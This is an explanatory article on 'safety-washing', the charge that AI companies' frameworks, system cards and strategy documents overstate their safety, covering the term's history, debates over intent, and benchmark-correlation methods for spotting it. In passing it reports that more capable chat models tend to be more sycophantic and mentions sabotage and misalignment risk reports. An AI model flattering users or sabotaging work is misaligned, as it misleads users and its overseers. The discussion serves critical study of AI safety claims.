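# Safety-washing as a charge against AI company safety publications

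## What is safety-washing, and where did the term come from?

Safety-washing is the practice of giving a misleading impression of how safe an AI company's products or conduct are. The word, which some writers spell without the hyphen, copies "greenwashing", the older accusation that a company presents itself or its products as better for the environment than they are. The most prominent targets of the charge today are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish at length about the dangers of their technology and their efforts to contain them. Critics who use the term think some of this writing improves the company's image more than it improves safety. Defenders of the companies reply that nothing a company could publish would satisfy these critics.

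### What the companies publish

In a strategy document, a company explains how it plans to handle the dangers of more powerful AI. Companies write these for legislators, journalists, potential recruits and other developers. The most demanding kind is the safety framework, in which a company names dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and links them to safeguards it says it will apply once a model has those capabilities. A framework's most important readers are regulators and outside evaluators, because it gives them something to check.

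The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Its 2025 edition notes that the idea for these frameworks came from METR. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), dates from September 2023 and has been revised many times. The July 2026 version describes the policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

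A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report how the model did on tests for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. Researchers, reporters and business customers read it to learn about the model. A risk report is a newer form. Analysts at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it goes beyond a system card because the company has to assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic adds that its own Risk Reports will contain its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify the risks. It aims to have credible independent parties review the reports, so outside specialists are a main audience.

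In early 2026, all of these applied to a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's framework at the time required a written case about misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) once a model crossed a threshold of skill at AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the company conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report on Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR published an outside review of it in March. The framework contained the promise, the system cards contained the test findings, and the risk report contained the argument, so a critic could think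 any of the three misleading, but for quite different reasons.

### The parts of the charge

Someone who accuses a company of safety-washing claims that a publication gave some audience a false or overstated impression of the company's safety, and that the company gained from it. Writers disagree on whether the company must also have meant to mislead.

The impression readers take from a publication may differ from what its text literally states. Anthropic's framework calls for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's plans for security, alignment and related work. Anthropic says the goals in it are "not hard commitments". A lawyer will notice that phrase, but a newspaper reader who hears only that the company has a safety roadmap may well believe the company has bound itself to follow it. An accuser has to decide which of these readers counts, and it would help to find out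 what such readers actually believed.

An accuser needs a fact that counts against the impression to call it false. The fact may be about the product, as when a model gives out dangerous instructions after the company implied that it would not. It may also be about conduct, as when a company describes safety as its priority but has only a handful of people working on it. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they can seldom see budgets or staff assignments, so accusations about conduct tend to depend on leaks, former employees and the company's own disclosures.

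Gain can mean customers, recruits, investment, goodwill among officials or a delay in regulation. Because nearly any company benefits from looking careful, gain is usually the easiest part of the charge to show, but it proves little. Requiring it does exclude some cases, such as a developer that misleads the public by exaggerating the danger of its own model and loses business as a result.

The charge also doesn't cover companies that publish nothing. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists several that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published anything, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Such a company may deserve harsher criticism than one with a flattering framework, and its signature may itself have misled people, but it has published much less that critics could call safety-washing.

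### Greenwashing and the hotel towel

The older word, "greenwashing", is usually traced to a 1986 essay by the environmentalist Jay Westerveld about a stay in Fiji. A hotel sign there had asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also saved the hotel money. Meanwhile, as Pierre-Louis recounts in *Greenwashing*, the hotel was expanding into the island's sensitive ecosystems. Westerveld combined "green" and "whitewash" to name the practice. The 1986 date is slightly uncertain, because the earliest printed use that the online dictionary Word Spy gives is from 1989.

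The sign was accurate, since washing fewer towels does save water. Westerveld objected to the impression it gave guests of the hotel. Later lists of greenwashing tactics also include misleading uses of true statements. Of the seven "sins" that the consultancy TerraChoice named in 2007, only "fibbing" is a plain falsehood. A company can commit others by stating something true but irrelevant, or by praising its product as the best in a category that harms the environment.

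Critics of greenwashing could often cite spending as well. Around the first Earth Day, in 1970, public utilities spent an estimated $300 million on advertising themselves as clean, eight times what they spent on research into reducing pollution. Comparing a company's spending on its image with its spending on the problem became a rule of thumb for judging greenwashing, and later writers on AI adopted it.

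### Ethics washing

AI got its own version of the word, "ethics-washing", in 2018. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments had come to treat talk of ethics as an easy alternative to law. A footnote credits the term to Chris Marsden, who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May that year. Wagner's corporate example is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company was acting. She declined any responsibility for a scandal in which the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

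Wagner went further than most accusers and proposed six minimum criteria for telling a "thick" commitment from a "thin" one. A company or government should

- involve the relevant stakeholders early and regularly;
- provide for independent outside oversight;
- be open about why it took its decisions;
- keep a stable list of standards and justify the choice of them;
- not let ethics stand in for fundamental rights;
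- explain how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when they conflict.

An outsider can check most of these without knowing anybody's motives.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the term better known the following year. He belonged to the group of experts that the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By his count, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. He complained that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines.

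When the European Commission presented its AI ethics guidelines in April, Metzinger attacked them in a newspaper article. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, says he was also disappointed. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), Metzinger urged universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

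AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* argues that companies profit from a debate about ethics because the longer it goes on, the longer it takes for laws to disrupt their business. Its examples include an institute for AI ethics in Munich that Facebook finances. AlgorithmWatch also reported that the guidelines' passage on long-term risks, such as superintelligent systems, was reduced to a hint in a footnote after two members of the group threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. In 2019, an AI company could evidently look responsible without mentioning such risks.

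Metzinger defines ethics washing as a way to hold off regulation. The Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, defines it more broadly as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others perceive a person or organisation. The term "safety-washing" inherited both motives, and critics do not always make clear which they mean. The motive affects what evidence would support the charge, because a company that wants to hold off a law will aim its publications at officials, while one that wants a good reputation can aim them at anyone.

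Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing by technology companies was on the rise, but described an opposite fault, "ethics bashing", among their critics. People who had seen ethics used as a façade began to dismiss moral philosophy altogether, as if it consisted of company boards and self-regulation schemes. Research on AI safety could suffer in the same way if readers come to see the word "safety" only as publicity.

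### From ethics to safety

In July 2022 Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" to people interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that featured it. Scholl took the story from a book critical of Chevron. He had confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements existed, and he thought the figures were plausible but possibly misleading.

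Scholl argued that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to make their projects look friendlier to it than they were. His one example from AI was a start-up that planned to train models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program operates another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the reasoning, the work would involve collecting feedback about what people prefer, and people often want AI systems to be able to act in the world. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but he had read only the company's website and said he might be missing something. He also granted that the hotels' towel signs probably do the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up care about it. He wanted a name for the practice because he thought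 people more easily notice, and so avoid, a thing that has one.

The term may not have been new, so it seems safer to credit Scholl with spreading it than with inventing it. A reader replied that they had heard "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly, as they recalled, on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. This recollection is weak evidence, but Wagner's essay and Marsden's talk also date from 2018, and "ethics-washing" could easily have led to "safety-washing".

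Much of the discussion under his post concerned researchers rather than companies. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues had introduced a questionnaire that asks researchers to explain how their paper reduces existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. One critic expected the questionnaire to make safety-washing worse, because almost any AI paper can be said to help with safety if it is described abstractly enough, and researchers would feel pressed to describe theirs that way. Someone who worked for Hendrycks answered that people exploit vagueness and personal influence much more easily than they exploit a specific form, and that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to attack. Both points apply to company frameworks, since demanding written safety claims will produce some empty ones but will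 also let others examine them.

In January 2023 another writer, who had drafted the piece before noticing Scholl's, published a longer warning against the practice. Its definition covers misleading people about whether a product or practice is safe and about whether safety is a big priority for the company. The writer listed some forms it might take. A company could concentrate on whichever approach to safety is convenient. It could talk about "safety" but mean other things the public wants, such as a model free of bias and hate. It could start a safety team and show it to the press without giving it much power. Or it could promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

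That last item doesn't quite fit the definition, since a company that mocks a worry is not pretending to have dealt with it. One reader objected to the item about bias, saying that preventing bias is safety work and that nobody yet knows the correct approach to safety.

The same writer described four harms:

- Confusion. Terms lose their meaning, and people who want to help lose sight of what matters.
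- Accidental harm. People go to work for a harmful project, or give it money, because they do not know what it does.
- False security. Everyone else prepares less for a danger that they believe somebody has in hand.
- Thwarted incentive. A company that already gets the credit for being safe has less reason to do the work.

The writer reasoned here by analogy and had no data from AI. The closest evidence was a marketing firm's survey about food, which found that claims about animal welfare and "natural" production on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The survey supports the idea that a company gains from such claims, but it doesn't show how far AI companies' customers, recruits or regulators react in the same way. One reader thought the damage was already under way at the largest companies, and complained that the mere existence of safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI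 had placated people who should have been pushing for a moratorium.

The word entered the research literature later in 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defined safetywashing as overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety by exaggerating the effectiveness of procedures, technical methods, evaluations and so forth. In the paper's first example, an organisation advertises its dedication to safety while very few of its researchers work on projects that improve safety. In the second, an organisation presents an advance in capability as an advance in safety. For instance, it might promote a method that improves a model's reasoning as bringing the model closer to human values, on the ground that humans prefer correct reasoning.

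Hendrycks and colleagues asked researchers to measure safety and general capability together, and to claim progress only where safety improves relative to capability. When a company trains a model to satisfy its users, for example, the model produces less toxic language, a common measure of safety, but it also becomes better at planning, writing code and much else that could make it dangerous. They also suggested that at least 30 percent of a laboratory's research scientists work on reducing risk. Critics can check a company against standards like these if the company discloses the figures. In 2024 Hendrycks and Mazeika, with a larger group of co-authors, used the term "safety-washing" in the title of a study of safety benchmarks.

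Early accusations of safety-washing were about a start-up's website, research papers and safety teams. Accusations about strategy documents came later, partly because few such documents existed at first. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote some months before the first safety framework appeared, but their definition already fitted such documents because a framework consists largely of the "procedures" and "evaluations" whose effectiveness a company might exaggerate.

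### How much a sign proves

Hotels hang notices asking guests to reuse towels whether they care about saving water or only about laundry bills, so a guest learns little about a hotel's motives from the notice. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact supports a charge. It is the probability of the fact if the charge is true, divided by its probability if the charge is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a certain company is safety-washing, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees a magazine profile of the company's safety team. If 90 percent of companies that safety-wash get such profiles, and 60 percent of other companies do, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent, so the profile barely changes the reader's estimate. Suppose instead that the reader learns that management overrules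 the team whenever it asks for a delay, which happens at 40 percent of companies that safety-wash and 4 percent of the others. The ratio is then 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to about 71 percent.

A ratio below 1 counts in the company's favour. A reader can multiply the ratios for several signs together only if the signs are independent of each other, both among companies that safety-wash and among companies that do not. A flattering profile and a handsome website may both result from the same publicity budget, in which case multiplying their ratios counts that budget twice.

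## Does the charge require an intent to deceive?

Critics who agree on every fact about a safety publication may still disagree on whether it is safety-washing, because the word covers three accusations. The first is knowing deception, where people at the company knew the publication would give a false impression and released it anyway. The second is incentive bias, where financial and reputational interests biased the work in the company's favour, although nobody planned it and everyone involved may be sincere. The third is misleading effect, where the publication leaves readers with a false impression, regardless of intent.

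Suppose a system card reports, under the heading "safety", that a new model does much better on a test of truthfulness than its smaller predecessor, as almost any larger model would. If the manager who approved the card knew that, the manager knowingly deceived readers. If the researchers never checked whether size explained the result, because a good result suited everyone they worked with, the fault was incentive bias. Either way, readers may conclude that the company has found a new way to make models honest. For a critic concerned with misleading effect, that false belief is enough to justify the charge of safety-washing.

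### What would prove each accusation

To prove knowing deception, a critic has to show what particular people knew and when they knew it. An internal message warning that the result came from size, followed by an announcement that ignored the warning, would be good proof. Outsiders seldom get hold of such messages. (Regulators and courts have their own definitions of deception, which need not match this one.)

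Incentive bias leaves no such message, so a critic has to look for a pattern. Suppose a critic finds ten errors in a company's safety publications, and nine make the company look better. If honest errors help and hurt the company equally often, the probability of exactly nine in ten is about 1 percent. If bias tilts 80 percent of errors in the company's favour, the probability is about 27 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of bias. Real cases are harder to judge, because critics notice flattering errors more readily than unflattering ones, and ten errors by one team may all come from a single mistaken assumption. People who joined a company because they believed in its approach might also err in its favour without any thought of money.

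A critic can show that a publication misled readers without showing what anyone at the company believed or intended. The critic needs to know what readers came to believe and whether it was true. A survey could settle the first point, and a test of the model might settle the second.

### The fellows programme

The three accusations were mixed together in a 2025 online argument about Anthropic's fellows programme, in which researchers spend some months on a project under a mentor. It began with a complaint that about one in six of the projects was not safety work. A defender of the programme did not dispute the figure and conceded that another sixth might serve both safety and capabilities, but thought this was a good ratio. They argued that research often ends up somewhere other than where it started, and that the world already invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety.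 They worried more about other things, including safety-washing.

Another commenter replied that it felt wrong to call a programme an AI safety programme if a sixth of its projects were about something else. They said applicants would want to know that in advance, because they might have to decide whether to refuse a project, and asked whether this wasn't a central example of safety-washing. They later said they did not think the researchers had done it intentionally, and suggested that "accidental safetywashing" might be a better term.

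The complaint was about a misleading effect on applicants. Someone could have tested it by asking them what share of the projects they expected to be safety work, but nobody did, and people argued about motives instead.

One reply gave two definitions of safety-washing. In the first, which follows the analogy with greenwashing, companies advertise their safety because they want good publicity, and the result is no research, fake research, or safety-themed research by people who mostly don't care about catastrophic risk. The writer thought the programme was nothing like this, since at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. The writer also held that this definition includes intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as "accidental first-degree murder".

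The definition doesn't quite support the comparison with first-degree murder, because it requires only a motive and not a specific intention. It mentions a wish for good publicity and a lack of concern about risk, but a company could have both without anyone setting out to deceive. Its marketing department, for example, might sincerely believe that the research it advertises is useful.

The second definition came from a 2024 paper on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Under this definition, a benchmark is safety-washed if its makers advertise it as a test of safety but its scores mostly follow general capability. The writer thought the programme was innocent under this definition too, even if the definition were stretched to cover capabilities research presented as safety research, because the one dual-use paper had safety applications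 and its authors had advertised it as capabilities work.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the argument took place, rejected the murder comparison. He said that most greenwashing and safety-washing involves no conscious scheming. When pressed for a definition, he defined safety-washing as safety research at an AI company that the company's economic and reputational incentives have substantially skewed. The research might contain reasoning errors that tend to benefit the company, or the work as a whole might be better explained by those incentives than by a neutral concern about risk. He added that the process could be subconscious or spread over many people, and that it is hard to judge because people can deceive themselves thoroughly.

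Habryka's definition carefully describes incentive bias, and other people had expressed the same worry without using the word "safety-washing". In *evhub's shortform*, evhub invited criticism of Anthropic for use by a team there that looks for the company's safety mistakes. One commenter argued that a workplace influences people in ways that are hard to notice, even when they are trying to do what matters for safety. The commenter did not think the question was whether one trusts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

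Incentives can also work by selection. One participant in the argument about the fellows was considering applying to the programme, but leaned towards thinking that any short-term project they could manage would do more harm than good. They suspected that people willing to do such research tend to lack a detailed picture of the harder problems to come. If so, a company could fill up with sincere people whose opinions happen to suit it, without anyone being corrupted or changing their mind.

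### The tobacco scientist

Habryka argued mainly by analogy. He said that billions of dollars depend on the success of AI companies, and that people would be suspicious of safety researchers in any other industry with such incentives, such as "cigarette safety" researchers employed by a big tobacco company. He had not looked into the fellows' papers and made no claim about their authors. He wanted people to be free to consider incentive bias a real possibility.

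A researcher who knew many of the people behind the papers objected that comparing them to tobacco scientists ignored how they had come to the work. As the researcher understood it, people at Anthropic had often spent years in a community devoted to the dangers of AI before joining the industry, while tobacco scientists did not usually have a similar background with cigarettes. Habryka doubted that this was true of most fellows, though the researcher later explained that the claim was about the supervisors. Habryka also thought such a background offered little protection, because a tobacco company's statisticians had presumably been trained for years by honest professors and almost certainly found some way to think of their own work as honest.

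The analogy is a reason to start with a higher estimate before looking at any particular paper. The objection also affects that starting estimate, but neither is evidence about the papers themselves. Getting that evidence would require comparing the fellows' work with similar work by people who have no stake in the company, or with what the fellows did before they joined.

The objector also considered "safety-washing" a personal attack on researchers and their motives, and asked why critics didn't just say "bad safety research". The objector accepted personal attacks on tobacco scientists, given good evidence, but thought the two papers in question were probably good for safety, and took the charge to mean that the papers were so obviously bad that only warped motives could explain them. Habryka answered that phrases like "personal attack" and "rude" invoke a social norm of requiring extra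 proof, which has no place in judging safety research from a leading AI company. The objector denied wanting extra proof out of politeness, and argued that simple error was the more likely explanation.

Habryka then complained that people keep twisting accusations of deception into accusations of conscious plotting, which nobody in the discussion had made. The astonished objector said they had never thought people used the word that way. Until then, the objector had been defending the researchers against a charge of knowing deception, while Habryka had been arguing that incentives biased them.

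A later commenter thought the quarrel over intent was really about blame, and argued that someone who provides a fig leaf for a dangerous business is responsible for it even if they have persuaded themselves that it's fine. Another participant compared the situation to a crowded subway car in which a passenger has squashed a stranger's food without noticing. The passenger will be baffled if you announce that you are holding them accountable, but will probably be sorry if you point at the food. That seems right about passengers, but as the participant admitted, it is less clear that pointing out the harm works on people whose salary depends on not noticing it.

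### Measuring the effect without the motive

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024), the source of the second definition, examines how far safety tests measure something other than general capability. If a test mostly measures capability, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model, and readers may mistake the higher score for progress on safety.

Their method has four steps.

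1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They did the same separately for 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions.
2. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
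3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's result on this combination is its capabilities score. In symbols, if *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities scores are *B* · *PC*₁. This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among chat models.
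4. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities scores. This correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100 percent if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

In an invented example, five models take two capability tests, in maths and reading, and three safety tests. The safety tests are one each for truthfulness, resistance to flattering the user, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

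| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resists flattery | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.9 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 50 | −1.1 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.0 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.8 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.2 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

Because there are only two capability tests and they broadly agree, the analysis gives both the same weight, 1/√2. Model A is 1.22 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.41 below in reading. Adding these gives −2.63, and multiplying by the weight gives about −1.9.

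The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. The same formula gives −90 percent for flattery and 0 for jailbreaks. If the maker of model D releases model E and advertises the ten-point gain in truthfulness as a safety advance, a critic can object that more capable models nearly always do better on this test. The critic could not make that objection if the company had advertised better resistance to flattery, because more capable models usually do worse on that test.

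Ren and colleagues used the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, as a reference point for a high correlation. Those sections correlate at 81.5 percent. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and they treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

Scores on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, had an 81.2 percent correlation with general capability, about as high as the correlation between two college maths exams. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −66.8 percent, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability closely enough to worry the researchers.

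The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, adds the error in the model's confidence to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across chat models, better Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based only on the confidence error. So a company that used the Brier score to compare a new model with an old one could report better-judged confidence when the new model had mainly learned more facts.

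When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, the score alone doesn't show whether a gain came from a model's size or from a new safety technique applied to an existing model. The benchmark still has value, because people have good reason to want a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, even if the improvement comes from size. A low correlation shows only that the benchmark measures something other than capability, and that something may have little to do with safety.

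### Later tests

The models in these experiments, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, are long out of date, so the individual figures are only of historical interest. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they were not very independent of one another.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and accounted for similarities within model families when estimating their margins of error. They also found that scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other kinds of safety test, although the average difference was small. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

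Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had split BBQ in two and found a more mixed result. The ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −37.3 percent, and the questions with enough information to answer correlated at 76.8 percent.

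Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that used another AI model as the judge resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so part of a high correlation may come from the format of the test. Results on TruthfulQA give this some support. When chat models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell to 32.8 percent. But it was 72.9 percent when the answers also had to be informative, which suggests that format explains only part of the correlation.

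The choice of score also matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A score that averaged success on safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the share of safe records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine models, and it fell as they expanded the sample to twenty. They also found that models with similar general knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The sample was small and the cause is unknown, but a company that wants credit for safety work would need to show a difference of this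 kind.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. A company can mislead readers with a benchmark that measures safety poorly, even if its scores are unrelated to capability.

### Which publications the method fits

This method suits system cards well, because they report scores on named tests that outsiders can run on many other models. According to Desai and colleagues, OpenAI reported accuracy on BBQ as its only bias benchmark when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. BBQ was one of two bias benchmarks reported for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who took a better BBQ score as proof of less prejudice could well have been wrong, and a critic can say so without leaked documents.

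A strategy document consists mostly of promises, and a promise to apply safeguards later has no score to compare across models. It may mislead because it is vague or because the company won't keep it, and correlating scores with capability can't detect either problem. The tests that trigger the safeguards do produce scores, but these should correlate with capability, since the tests exist to detect dangerous capabilities when they appear. Ren and colleagues found this correlation for a test of knowledge useful for weapons, and did not count the test as prone to safety-washing.

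### Arguing one thing and being heard as another

*Safetywashing* is mostly about misleading effect, whatever the intent. It says that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" "intentionally or not", and calls it a mistake that Google DeepMind reported the part of BBQ that correlates with capability as a measure of safety. But the paper also makes a claim about motives, that companies often engage in safetywashing "for the sake of appearances", especially under pressure from the public or regulators. That claim may be true, but a table of correlations can't establish it, because the table would look the same if every company had chosen its benchmarks innocently.

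A critic who cites such a table against a system card is therefore likely to end up in an argument about the researchers' sincerity. The critic means that readers will mistake a larger model for a safer one, but the company's researchers hear an accusation of lying. They reply that they sincerely care about AI risk, as the defenders of the fellows programme said of its mentors. That reply can be true without answering the criticism. It also does little to rebut a charge of incentive bias, because Habryka's definition already allows for sincere people.

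Confusion over whether the word implies intent can also help the critic. "Safety-washing" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, so a critic who has shown only that a publication misleads may damage a company's reputation as much as one who has proved a lie. If challenged, the critic can say that the word never implied intent. The commenter who first applied it to the fellows programme had to add a note saying they didn't mean that the researchers had done it on purpose. They could have avoided this by writing that a sixth of the projects were not about safety and that applicants ought to know.

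## How have critics applied the charge to AI companies' strategy documents?

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, seven months before the first safety framework. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Within weeks, people who fear that AI will kill everyone had criticised the document for putting off caution, and people who worry about the harm AI does today had criticised it for discussing the wrong dangers. Others dismissed its talk of AGI as marketing.

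### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's chief executive wrote the document three months after the company released ChatGPT (Altman, 2023). He argued mainly for gradual release, in which OpenAI would put out a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them. He thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand and regulate the technology and adapt the economy while the stakes were still fairly low.

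Altman added that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. He wrote that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential", though some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious. OpenAI would significantly change its plans, he said, if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. He also thought that safety and capability often had to advance together but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, though he did not say how to measure it.

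Other passages dealt with restraints OpenAI already had: a cap on its shareholders' returns, a nonprofit parent that could override commercial interests, and a charter clause about helping a rival project late in the development of AGI instead of racing it. Altman thought efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and he promised more detail later that year. He suggested that at some point outsiders might need to review models before training began, and the leading companies might have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

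### The ExxonMobil comparison

Scott Alexander's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compares OpenAI's strategy document to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement on climate change. In the statement, the oil company calls preventing climate change its core value, says it has consulted the world's top environmentalists, and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist who reads it is touched at first, but then wonders whether the threat becomes real at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and whether the company will just keep pumping oil until then.

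The environmentalist ends up suspecting either that ExxonMobil is lying, or that it is honest but so biased by its dependence on oil that it will wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes. Alexander doesn't use the word "safety-washing" for either possibility.

Alexander argued that OpenAI's ordinary business was already doing harm, though it had not yet built anything very dangerous, because it left researchers less time to learn to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, twenty years away, but after OpenAI's advances the forecast moved to 2031, only eight years away. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but on his argument even a chatbot that is harmless in itself does damage if it speeds up the whole industry.

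Alexander then compared OpenAI's case for gradual release with what the company was doing. If OpenAI wanted society to adjust to each system, he argued, it would wait to release the next one until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from the last. Instead, it had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. He wrote that this was gradual only in that OpenAI wasn't doing all its research in secret and releasing the results at once.

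This is Alexander's most useful point for anyone making the charge, because outsiders can check release dates. But full adaptation is too strict a standard, since, as one of his readers pointed out, society hasn't fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media. A looser standard would support his argument almost as well. If a release is meant to let people learn from it, the next one should wait until they have had time to learn something, and he thought researchers had barely begun to study ChatGPT.

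### The reasons OpenAI might have had

OpenAI may have had better reasons for its pace than the one it published. Alexander hadn't asked the company, but he guessed at three arguments from debates he had heard:

- **The race.** Research on controlling AI is more valuable when the AI is nearly dangerous. A careful company with a two-year lead should therefore keep going at full speed now, and use up its lead on a pause just before the dangerous systems arrive.
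- **Computing power.** If companies do the research now, they will find the efficient methods early. After that, progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they hold back, an AI slightly smarter than people might discover the methods they missed and improve itself very quickly.
- **The fire alarm.** Some day an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments act. Moving faster now might bring that day years, and not just months, before the most dangerous systems exist.

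Alexander doubted all three arguments. Leads in AI had not lasted, since several rivals had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The alignment researchers he had talked to said existing systems already gave them enough to work on. He also objected that all three arguments assume the companies rushing ahead now will behave responsibly later, when behaving irresponsibly will be more profitable.

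If OpenAI did reason in one of these ways, its document was misleading in an unusual way, because Altman gave a reason that could not justify the company's speed and left out reasons that might have. He came closest to the argument about computing power when he wrote that a slower takeoff, meaning slower progress from the first AGI to far more capable systems, would be easier to make safe.

Alexander also considered that the reason might be money. In that case OpenAI would be a normal corporation that publishes nice statements to defuse criticism. He was writing a few months after the collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had also published well-written statements about doing good. Alexander wished he had been more suspicious of FTX. But he noted that OpenAI had expressed concern about safety since its founding in 2015.

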